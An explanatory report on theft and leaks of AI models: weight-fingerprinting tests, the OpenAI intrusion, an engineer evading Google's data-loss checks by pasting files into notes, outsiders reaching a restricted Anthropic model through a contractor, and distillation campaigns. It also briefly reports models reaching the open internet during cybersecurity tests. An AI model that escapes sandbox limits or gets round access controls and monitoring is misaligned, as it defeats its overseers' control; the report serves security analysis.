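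Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing layers or units, makes direct comparison harder because the matrices no longer have the same shape, but matching still works. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues could identify which layers Meta had kept. Meta had also cut each feed-forward block from 14,336 units to 8,192, and they found that the units it kept in the first block came from all over the original block. They also took a descendant of Llama 2 and replaced its feed-forward blocks, one at a time, with new ones trained from scratch to imitate the old. The test still detected the connection every time, even when they applied it to the replaced block.

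In merging, a developer averages the weights of several models, often fine-tuned versions of the same base. Bin Adil and Aamir try to recover the recipe. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights, b the same sample from the base, and x₁ and x₂ those from two possible ingredients, then

y − b ≈ α₁(x₁ − b) + α₂(x₂ − b)

and ordinary least squares gives the proportions α₁ and α₂. Subtracting the base is essential. The ingredients are more than 99% similar to begin with, and only what each learned in fine-tuning tells them apart. In one merge with a published recipe, the method came within 0.011 of the true proportions.

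It is less reliable at showing that a merge took place. Adding a second source model nearly always improves the fit a little, even if that model was never used. Bin Adil and Aamir found that an unused model removes about 25% of the remaining error, while a real merge that was later fine-tuned removes about 40%. They set the threshold at 30%, which leaves only a small margin against wrongly flagging an innocent model.

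### What a match shows about theft

A p-value of 1/100 is fairly weak evidence if a developer is screening many models. If it tests 1,000 and one is a copy, the test will flag the copy and about ten unrelated models, so any flagged model has only about a one in eleven chance of being the copy. The much smaller p-values from matching largely remove this problem. Bin Adil and Aamir report no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, but even if those comparisons were independent, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

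Even a match that is certainly not a coincidence shows only that two sets of weights have a common origin. Zhu and colleagues' method cannot tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. If two companies each fine-tuned Llama 2, their models would match even though neither company had used the other's model. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related even if they only started from the same random numbers. A match does not show which model came first, though release dates or training records may.

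As with Miqu, the weights also cannot show whether anyone gave permission. Meta's Code Llama gets a result of 0.01 against Llama 2, the same as a model built in breach of the licence would. In the Pangu case, a decisive match would contradict Huawei's account of how it trained the model, and Alibaba might have a complaint about attribution. But Alibaba had already released Qwen2.5-14B publicly, so copying it would not be a theft of weights.

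A match is strong evidence of a leak or theft only if the ancestor model's developer never published its weights or shared them with the suspect. In that case the weights must have got out, but the match does not show how.

The absence of a match does not prove that a model was developed independently either, because all these tests classify a distilled model as independent of the original. To check for distillation, investigators have to rely on tests that use only the models' outputs.

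### Who can make the comparison

Every test described here needs both sets of weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference database covers 37 base models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, all of which outsiders can download. If somebody published a disguised copy of a closed model, their tool would have nothing to compare it with and would probably report no match.

The closed model's developer could download such a copy and run the test itself. Zhu and colleagues show that the developer would not have to trust the suspect, because a low p-value is valid however the other model was made. Outsiders would still have to take the developer's word for the result, as they would with a watermark.

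If the suspect offers its model only through an API, the developer cannot run the test either without first obtaining the model's weights, through the suspect's cooperation or perhaps a court order.

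## Thefts at OpenAI and Google that outsiders learned of late

When a thief keeps stolen material private, outsiders have no suspect model to test, and they learn of the theft only when somebody who has seen the victim's records talks. Two thefts show how long that can take. In early 2023 a hacker stole technical details from OpenAI. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the computers that train Google's models. As far as outsiders know, neither took any model weights.

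Each case involved a detection lag, from the theft until the company noticed it, and a disclosure lag, from then until the public found out. Better monitoring can shorten only the detection lag.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that broke the story, attributes this to two people familiar with the incident. They also said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI.

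If that is right, the intruder did not take the weights. But outsiders have only the word of two anonymous people, and any claim that an intruder did not reach a system relies on logs that may be incomplete. This matters because OpenAI had GPT-4's weights at around the time of the intrusion.

The forum discussions alone may have been valuable, since engineers discussing a design might well reveal parts of a model's architecture. Nobody has publicly disclosed which details the hacker copied.

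In April 2023 OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in San Francisco and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two sources, this was because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because the executives believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security.

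The first reason explains why OpenAI had no customers to warn, but it has no bearing on the value of the stolen secrets. The second is weaker, because a private individual can sell what he takes, and "no known ties" means only that OpenAI had found none without asking the agencies best placed to look.

The New York Times published its story on 4 July 2024, judging by Fortune's report the next day (Fortune, 2024). The staff had known for at least 14 months by then, so even a secret shared with a whole company can stay out of the press for more than a year.

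There may have been a second incident. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises a podcast interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect weights and key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. A few weeks later, he said, OpenAI suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to some board members.

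The New York Times took this to be the 2023 intrusion. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the paper that the company had dealt with the intrusion and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. Either somebody has the order of events wrong, or Aschenbrenner meant another incident, about which the public knows almost nothing. He also said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, other employees had a reason to keep quiet.

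### The files Linwei Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied the contents of Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said that this helped him evade immediate detection, but did not say which check he had avoided. Such systems often recognise a sensitive file by its name, its label or its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anything in the file changes. Pasting the text into a new note produces a file with a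 different hash and without the original name or label.

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, at roughly $14,800 a month. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop software for managing AI data centres. He did not tell Google about either company.

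On 2 December 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 4, 6 and 8 December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the door of his American office to make it look as though he was at work there.

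Google does not seem to have looked further back at that point. Ding resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Google had been logging its employees' file transfers, but nobody had reviewed Ding's until then.

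Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in the three weeks between the interview and the search. He did so less than two weeks before he resigned, according to trial evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and therefore after signing the statement that he no longer had any. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before the flight.

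Ding gave himself away mostly through publicity. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" for the technology. An engineer who took the same files and kept quiet about them might have left with only the December upload on his record.

### What he took, and what the courts decided

Prosecutors' figures for the amount taken grew. They cited more than 500 files in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), more than 1,000 files eleven months later, and more than 2,000 pages at the trial. The figures are consistent, since files are not pages and "more than 500" is also true of 1,000. But both file counts refer to the same cloud account, which the FBI had searched in January 2024. Even after obtaining the whole collection, investigators apparently needed months to work out how much of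 it was confidential.

The later indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, covering Google's own AI chips, its systems built on chips bought from other companies, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Prosecutors did not mention model weights. That doesn't strictly rule out that Ding took some, because his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the AI models in the data centres as well as the machines.

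His method makes it very unlikely that he took model weights, though. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text come to about six megabytes. One terabyte of weights is more than 150,000 times as much, which is too much to move through a note-taking application.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco took three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that his actions will benefit a foreign government. The defence had argued that the documents did not legally count as trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

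In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Linwei Ding's theft convictions but threw out his espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reasoning, which concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. The dates probably hurt the prosecution, because Ding did not apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai until December 2023, well after the copying. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done.

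The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four companies connected to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme it accuses of funding Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing. The courts have settled that Ding took the files, but who was meant to benefit is still unresolved more than four years after the first upload.

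### Two lags in opposite proportions

| | OpenAI intrusion | Ding's copying at Google |
|---|---|---|
| The theft | Early 2023, exact date not public | 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 |
| The company notices | April 2023 at the latest | About 29 December 2023 |
| The public learns of it | 4 July 2024 | March 2024 |
| Detection lag | Under four months | 19 months from the first upload, 8 from the last |
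| Disclosure lag | At least 14 months | A little over two months |
| Source of the public's knowledge | Two people who spoke to a newspaper | A criminal charge |

The limit of four months for OpenAI assumes that the hacker first got in during 2023. It could have been a matter of days.

Google was slow to notice the theft from its systems. The company then reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, and prosecutors filed charges in open court, so the public learned of the theft soon after Google did. OpenAI seems to have noticed its theft much sooner, but it told no authority. Prosecutors therefore had no case to file, and the public found out only when two people chose to disclose the theft. Neither theft became public through a law requiring developers to report it.

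Both long delays could occur in the same theft. If a company took as long to notice as Google did, and the news then took as long to get out as it did at OpenAI, the public would learn of the theft about 33 months after the thief took the first file. Neither delay is an upper limit, because both come from thefts that became public.

### Why an insider is harder to notice

An intruder using someone else's account usually has to do things the owner would not, such as logging in from an unfamiliar place or device, looking around in systems the owner never opens, and trying to gain further permissions. Any of these steps may raise an alarm.

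Prosecutors described controls at Google that were well suited to catching such a person. Google identified every device before letting it join the network, and employees needed a second proof of identity besides their password. Software compared the location of each login with the door where the employee had last used a badge, and alerted the security team if one person appeared to be in two places. Google also restricted the most sensitive files to people who needed them for their work.

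Ding was one of those people. He used his own account on his own work laptop to open files that he had permission to read, so the access logs would have looked much like those from his normal work. The upload should have stood out, but he had disguised the files. If he had spread the 1,000 files evenly over the period, he would have sent about three a day.

A company could investigate every upload to a personal account, but most would be harmless. Suppose that 10,000 engineers each upload one innocent file a week, such as a payslip. That makes 520,000 uploads a year, and a thief's 1,000 would be about one in 500. A tool that picks out confidential content would narrow the search, but Ding's copying and pasting may have been meant to defeat that kind of tool.

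An insider can also offer an innocent explanation, which the stranger in OpenAI's messaging system could not have done. When Google caught Ding's December upload, he said he was saving a record of his work, and the company took a signed promise from him instead of searching his history. Google had detected the transfer in less than a week, but it took three more weeks to recognise it as a theft.

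Google had suffered a similar theft before, on a larger scale. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in its self-driving car programme, downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected internal server. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors argued that he "took a trade secret on his way out the door". He was sentenced to 18 months in prison. That case also concerned technical files, and the department's account of the sentencing does not mention weights.

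However, a company can reconstruct far more once it suspects an insider. Google knew whose history to search, and the FBI knew which house to search. OpenAI apparently couldn't identify its hacker, and only believed that the person was a private individual.

The size of a weights file would not necessarily expose an insider who stole it, because some engineers move checkpoints between servers as part of their work. A transfer of several terabytes may be routine for them, and only its destination would be unusual.

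## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: a restricted model used without permission

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, without the company's permission. Like Ding's copying at Google, this depended on someone with legitimate access, but the group used the model where it was hosted and didn't need to take any files.

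### What Anthropic had restricted, and why

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The first reports of unauthorised use came two weeks later, although Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* puts the gap at only one week. The difference matters for working out how long the outsiders had access.

Anthropic restricted Mythos to 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic said that in the previous few weeks Mythos had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years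 old.

An attacker could use the same ability to break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 10 hours or more. Mythos was the first frontier model to complete it. However, it failed another simulation involving industrial equipment, and the simulated networks lacked many of the defences of real ones. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn the flaws it found into complete attacks.

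To prevent misuse, Anthropic relied more on choosing who could use Mythos than on limiting what they could do with it. Its terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, and it ran classifiers, programs that flag suspicious exchanges, to watch for misuse such as writing computer worms. But it did not block flagged exchanges, because defenders need to test attacks on their own systems.

More than 50 organisations were involved. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access and that somebody was bound to let an outsider in. A simple calculation supports his view. If 2,500 people had access and each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance that at least one would do so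 would be about 92%.

Lindner's estimate covers only the partners. Anthropic had also given early versions of Mythos to outside testers, and AI companies often hire contractors for such work, as Jungco notes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

### Two weeks of reported use

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorised access on 21 April. An anonymous source said that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models.

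Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reports that the source worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that this contractor evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined the source's permissions with details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models, and made an informed guess about where Mythos was hosted. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), called the Mythos breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness".

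The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work and gave Mythos harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to Gizmodo, the source told Bloomberg that the members wanted to try out new models, not to do damage with them. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions that the source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Someone who works for an evaluator could plausibly have such access, since much evaluation takes place before a model's release.

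To support the story, the source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. Anthropic said the same day that it was looking into a report that outsiders had reached Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* describes that environment as a computer system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company also said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems.

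### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed less than many headlines suggested. Its statement acknowledged a report and an investigation, but did not say that the report was true.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor | Anthropic's statement |
| The source could use Mythos when speaking to Bloomberg | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
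| The group got in on 7 April and used the model regularly | Mainly the source's word |
| The group did not use Mythos for cyberattacks | The source's word |
| The group could use other unreleased models | The source's word |
| The access did not spread beyond the vendor's environment | Anthropic's statement that it had no evidence of this |

The demonstration is the best evidence that the access was real. A live demonstration is harder to fake than a screenshot, but a window labelled "Mythos" could still pass requests to another model. A reporter could guard against this by setting a task that only Mythos was known to solve. Anthropic had an obvious reason to deny the story if it was false, and did not, which also makes it likely that the group had access.

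The source's account of how the group used Mythos is weaker evidence. The source took part in the events and feared reprisals, so had a reason to describe the use as harmless. Anthropic's assurance about its own systems also has a weakness, because the company gave it on the day the story broke, when it may not have examined all the relevant records.

The outcome of the investigation remains unclear. SingerLewak, an accounting firm, noted in its summary *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) that by 29 April Anthropic had not named the vendor, explained exactly how the group got in or disclosed what it might have obtained. Anthropic updated its Project Glasswing page in October without mentioning the incident, though it may have published its findings elsewhere.

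Anthropic has also not said whether its monitoring had detected anything before reporters contacted it. Its statement suggests that it had not, since it referred to "a report", most likely Bloomberg's enquiry. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic could have left the access open to watch the group, as companies sometimes do with intruders, but that would have been a strange risk to take with a model it considered too dangerous to sell.

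Anthropic therefore probably missed the access for two weeks. Google took much longer, 19 months, in the Ding case. Anthropic found out sooner because a participant chose to show the model to a newspaper, and better monitoring had little to do with it. As a result, Anthropic and the public learned of the access at almost the same time.

### What a developer can see

A developer running a model on its own servers can record the account, API key, network address and time of each request. It can also store the contents of requests, unless it has promised not to. It can often use these records to spot a stolen key. If a customer in London normally sends 500 requests during office hours, and its key suddenly sends 20,000 at night from an unfamiliar network, somebody else is probably using the key.

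The same records are much harder to interpret when outsiders use a contractor's permissions. The account belongs to a company that is supposed to have access, and the log identifies an individual only if each worker has separate credentials. Suppose a vendor employs 50 testers who share one key and each send 200 requests a day, for a total of 10,000. Five outsiders sending 40 requests each would add only 2%, which could easily pass for normal variation. If every tester had a separate key and the outsiders all used one tester's, that key's traffic would double from 200 requests to 400.

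IP addresses may not help either. If the testers' requests pass through a platform run by the vendor, Anthropic may see only the platform's address, regardless of who typed the request. The vendor could see where each user connected from, but its staff may work from home or travel. Google's comparison of logins with badge readers would help little with people who never enter the developer's offices.

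Even separate credentials cannot prove who used the model. If a tester lends an account to a friend, the log shows the tester's name. If the tester runs a request suggested by a friend, the account, key and address are all genuine. The use is unauthorised because of its purpose, which the developer has to infer from the content of the request.

In this case the content was apparently unremarkable too. A company that evaluates models may ask for almost anything, including simple websites. The same requests would have looked odd from a Project Glasswing partner, because the partners had agreed to use Mythos only for cybersecurity. But the classifiers Anthropic describes were designed to detect signs of cyberattacks, so they would have missed a group building websites even if they covered the vendor's platform. Anthropic has not said whether they did.

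The records may also have been spread across several companies. Techopedia's sources linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the systems behind Anthropic's ordinary API. If they are right, the most useful logs may have belonged to the vendor. Partners could also reach Mythos through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. A developer would need the cooperation of all these companies to check every route for unauthorised use.

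Once a developer knows what to look for, it can search old records. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet. Those cases were probably easier to find than unauthorised use, because a transcript recognisably shows a model contacting an outside website, while an unauthorised person's request to build a website looks like everyone else's. Still, with the contractor's name and the dates, Anthropic could have compared the contractor's assigned tasks with the requests the account had sent.

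Such a search is possible only if someone has kept the transcripts. Many business customers don't want a developer to store their confidential requests. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026). Such monitoring can catch misuse that the developer has anticipated. But a developer that keeps no content cannot search it later for misuse it hadn't anticipated, although it may still have records of accounts and usage volumes.

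### What revoking access can undo

Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone outside obtained the weights, although Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline says that the group "leaked" Mythos. Unlike Meta with LLaMA, Anthropic could therefore cut the group off by disabling the worker's account and replacing any keys the group knew.

Shared credentials also complicate this, because cancelling a key that a whole team uses stops the team's legitimate work until the developer issues new ones. The developer also has to find every way in. Moving Mythos to a new address would not be enough if the worker's permissions still gave access to other models, as the source claimed they did. The developer would also need to cancel any further keys or accounts the group had created while it had access.

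Outsiders can keep the answers a model gives them. A simple website hardly matters, but a description of an unknown browser flaw would stay useful to an attacker until developers had fixed it and users had installed the update. Covering the incident, Fortune (2026) warned that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed, and on that view two weeks is a long time. The source said that the group had not looked for flaws, but only someone with complete logs could check that claim.

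The model's answers could also be used to train another model (distillation), though that normally takes far more requests than a few hobbyists would send. The group had learned how an unreleased model behaved, and Anthropic could not take back that knowledge.

Part of the group's advantage over ordinary customers lasted only about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the general public. But Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, whereas Anthropic had deliberately chosen not to block its partners' dangerous requests to Mythos Preview. If the vendor's version had the same settings, the group had access in April to capabilities that the public still could not use in June.

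Anthropic also had to consider whether others had used similar routes without telling a newspaper. Closing one contractor's account would not stop outsiders who were using other accounts. Lindner went further, saying that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The group's success at least shows that the restriction was weak, and the model had been in use outside Anthropic for several weeks before the announcement.

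### The xAI key of July 2025

The xAI exposure that Delaney and Acharya describe involved more models, but there is less evidence that anyone used them. A US government staff member accidentally exposed an API key that reportedly gave access to at least 52 internal models. To reach Mythos, the outsiders needed a contractor's permissions and a good guess at the model's location. An exposed key can be enough by itself, because the server treats anyone who presents it as its owner.

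A key issued to one person is easier to deal with than a vendor's shared credentials, because xAI could cancel it without locking out anyone else, and every request made with it after the exposure would be suspect. A separate problem is that the key opened more than one model. If it had worked for only one, the damage would have been limited to that model, however many people found the key.

Outsiders could have used 52 models. To find out whether any did, xAI would have to check the key's logs for requests that the staff member had not made.

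## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026, and identifying a model behind an API

Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers and train another model on them. During 2026, American developers and security agencies accused several Chinese companies of distilling frontier models in this way on a very large scale. The developers could describe the campaigns in detail because their own servers had answered the requests. Outsiders see only the resulting model, which can be hard to tell from a stolen copy of the original.

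### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
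| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

The average is only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore had to recognise the accounts as a group. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The content of the requests also helped, because a harmless-looking request, such as one for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

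Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes it harder to tell who sent each request. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. But it described its evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check it.

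Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. The victims of the weight thefts described so far did not see this much of what the other side was doing.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The company said DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In a passage of the memo quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also said that Chinese companies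 now clean the answers they collect and combine them with other training methods. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers had already seen people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security.

### The replies, and a much larger campaign

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusations. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property.

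In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well. Alibaba did not reply to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Even if he is right about both, Alibaba could still have done what Anthropic describes. Computer Weekly objects that the American developers are themselves accused of training their models on other people's data without permission. That may weaken their moral case, but it doesn't help establish who ran the accounts.

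Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the total for the three companies in February. At its peak the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, another Chinese company, so the account used for a request does not by itself prove who sent it.

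According to the same publication, seven Chinese labs have run further campaigns since February. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

On 8 September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published their own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name the four companies that Anthropic had accused by June, add StepFun and Z.AI, and judge that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' records, so their advisory is not necessarily independent confirmation.

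Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs developers can look for, such as use at all hours without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and accounts that act in sync. An honest company with automated customer service might show the first sign and perhaps the second. The signs together are stronger evidence of distillation, though a careful distiller can spread its requests over more accounts.

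### Why the result is an imitation

In distillation, developers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. Training adjusts the student's own weights to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to the same question.

The student learns about the teacher only from its answers. Suppose the teacher would answer a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A company that asks once gets one word and cannot tell how likely the other answer was. It could estimate this by asking a hundred times, but it could not do so for every question, and it learns nothing directly about questions it never sends. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A model trained on such grades learns what Claude rates highly, but does not necessarily learn to write like Claude.

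Nobody has published a good measure of how much the campaigns contributed to the companies' models. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 151 billion tokens, or about 1% of the 13 trillion that Yoon and colleagues gave for Pangu's training, and DeepSeek's 150,000 come to about 0.001%. The share of tokens is a poor guide, because a small set of worked solutions late in training can improve a model more than a large amount of ordinary text. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

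The three agencies call distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude seem too few to support that claim. DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI's models, for which no comparable figures are public. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

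### Is distillation a release?

The case for counting distillation as a release is that the teacher's developer can't take the student back and, if the student's maker publishes its weights, anyone can download abilities that the developer had kept behind an API. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to such a model. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, described the practice as theft, according to Just Security.

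On the other hand, the developer was selling those answers. A customer who had paid honestly and trained a model on them would have broken the terms of service, but would have received only what the developer was willing to sell. AI companies also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusation in a long debate over how to distinguish fraud from standard practice.

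If Anthropic is right about the false identities and stolen API keys, the campaigns were unauthorised access, however the student model trained on Claude's outputs is classified. The student is better treated as a release of some of Claude's abilities than as a release of Claude itself. Counting it as a release of Claude would put Claude in the same category as LLaMA, whose leaked weights anyone could run, even though nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners is known to hold Claude's weights.

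### When a service answers under another name

An app may show a model's name above an answer, but nothing in the answer proves that the named model wrote it. Anthropic claims that Moonshot served Claude to users who had asked for its own model, Kimi, and kept the exchanges for training. American developers may do something similar to suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that the agencies' advisory suggests moving them to a less capable model without telling them.

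Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to identify it, because a language model cannot look up which model it is. It gives the name that its training and instructions make most likely. Developers usually teach a model its name with examples late in training, or put the name in hidden instructions added to every conversation. Whoever runs a stolen model can change both, and so can a service that forwards its users' questions to somebody else's model.

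The opposite mistake is at least as common. A student model trained on Claude's answers may call itself Claude because Claude identifies itself in some of them. A model may also pick up the name without any distillation, if its developer trained it on web pages containing copied chatbot conversations. A model's use of a rival's name is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it proves very little by itself.

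Shared errors are better evidence than shared correct answers that two models have a common source. Any two good models will give Paris as the capital of France, so their agreement is not evidence of a link. There are many ways to get the birthplace of an obscure poet wrong, so two models that give the same wrong village may have a common source. Suppose that unrelated models share a particular wrong answer 5% of the time. If the questions are independent, the probability that two unrelated models share five such answers is about one in three million. In practice the questions are rarely independent, because both models may have been trained on the same mistaken web page.

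If a suspect model knows a fact that appeared only in one developer's private training data, the knowledge must have come from that developer somehow. But this doesn't prove that the suspect is a copy of the developer's model either, because a distilled model could have learned the fact from the original model's answers.

### Comparing many answers at once

A statistical test can combine small differences across hundreds of answers, even if no single difference would mean much. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for customers who want to check that a service is giving them the model they pay for. The customer collects answers from the service and from a reference, such as the Llama weights that Meta publishes, and tests whether both sets could come from the same model.

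In the main experiment Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of each. They drew an average of 10 answers per fragment from each model, because a model's answers to the same question vary. For two answers to the same fragment, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then calculated

distance = R + S − 2B

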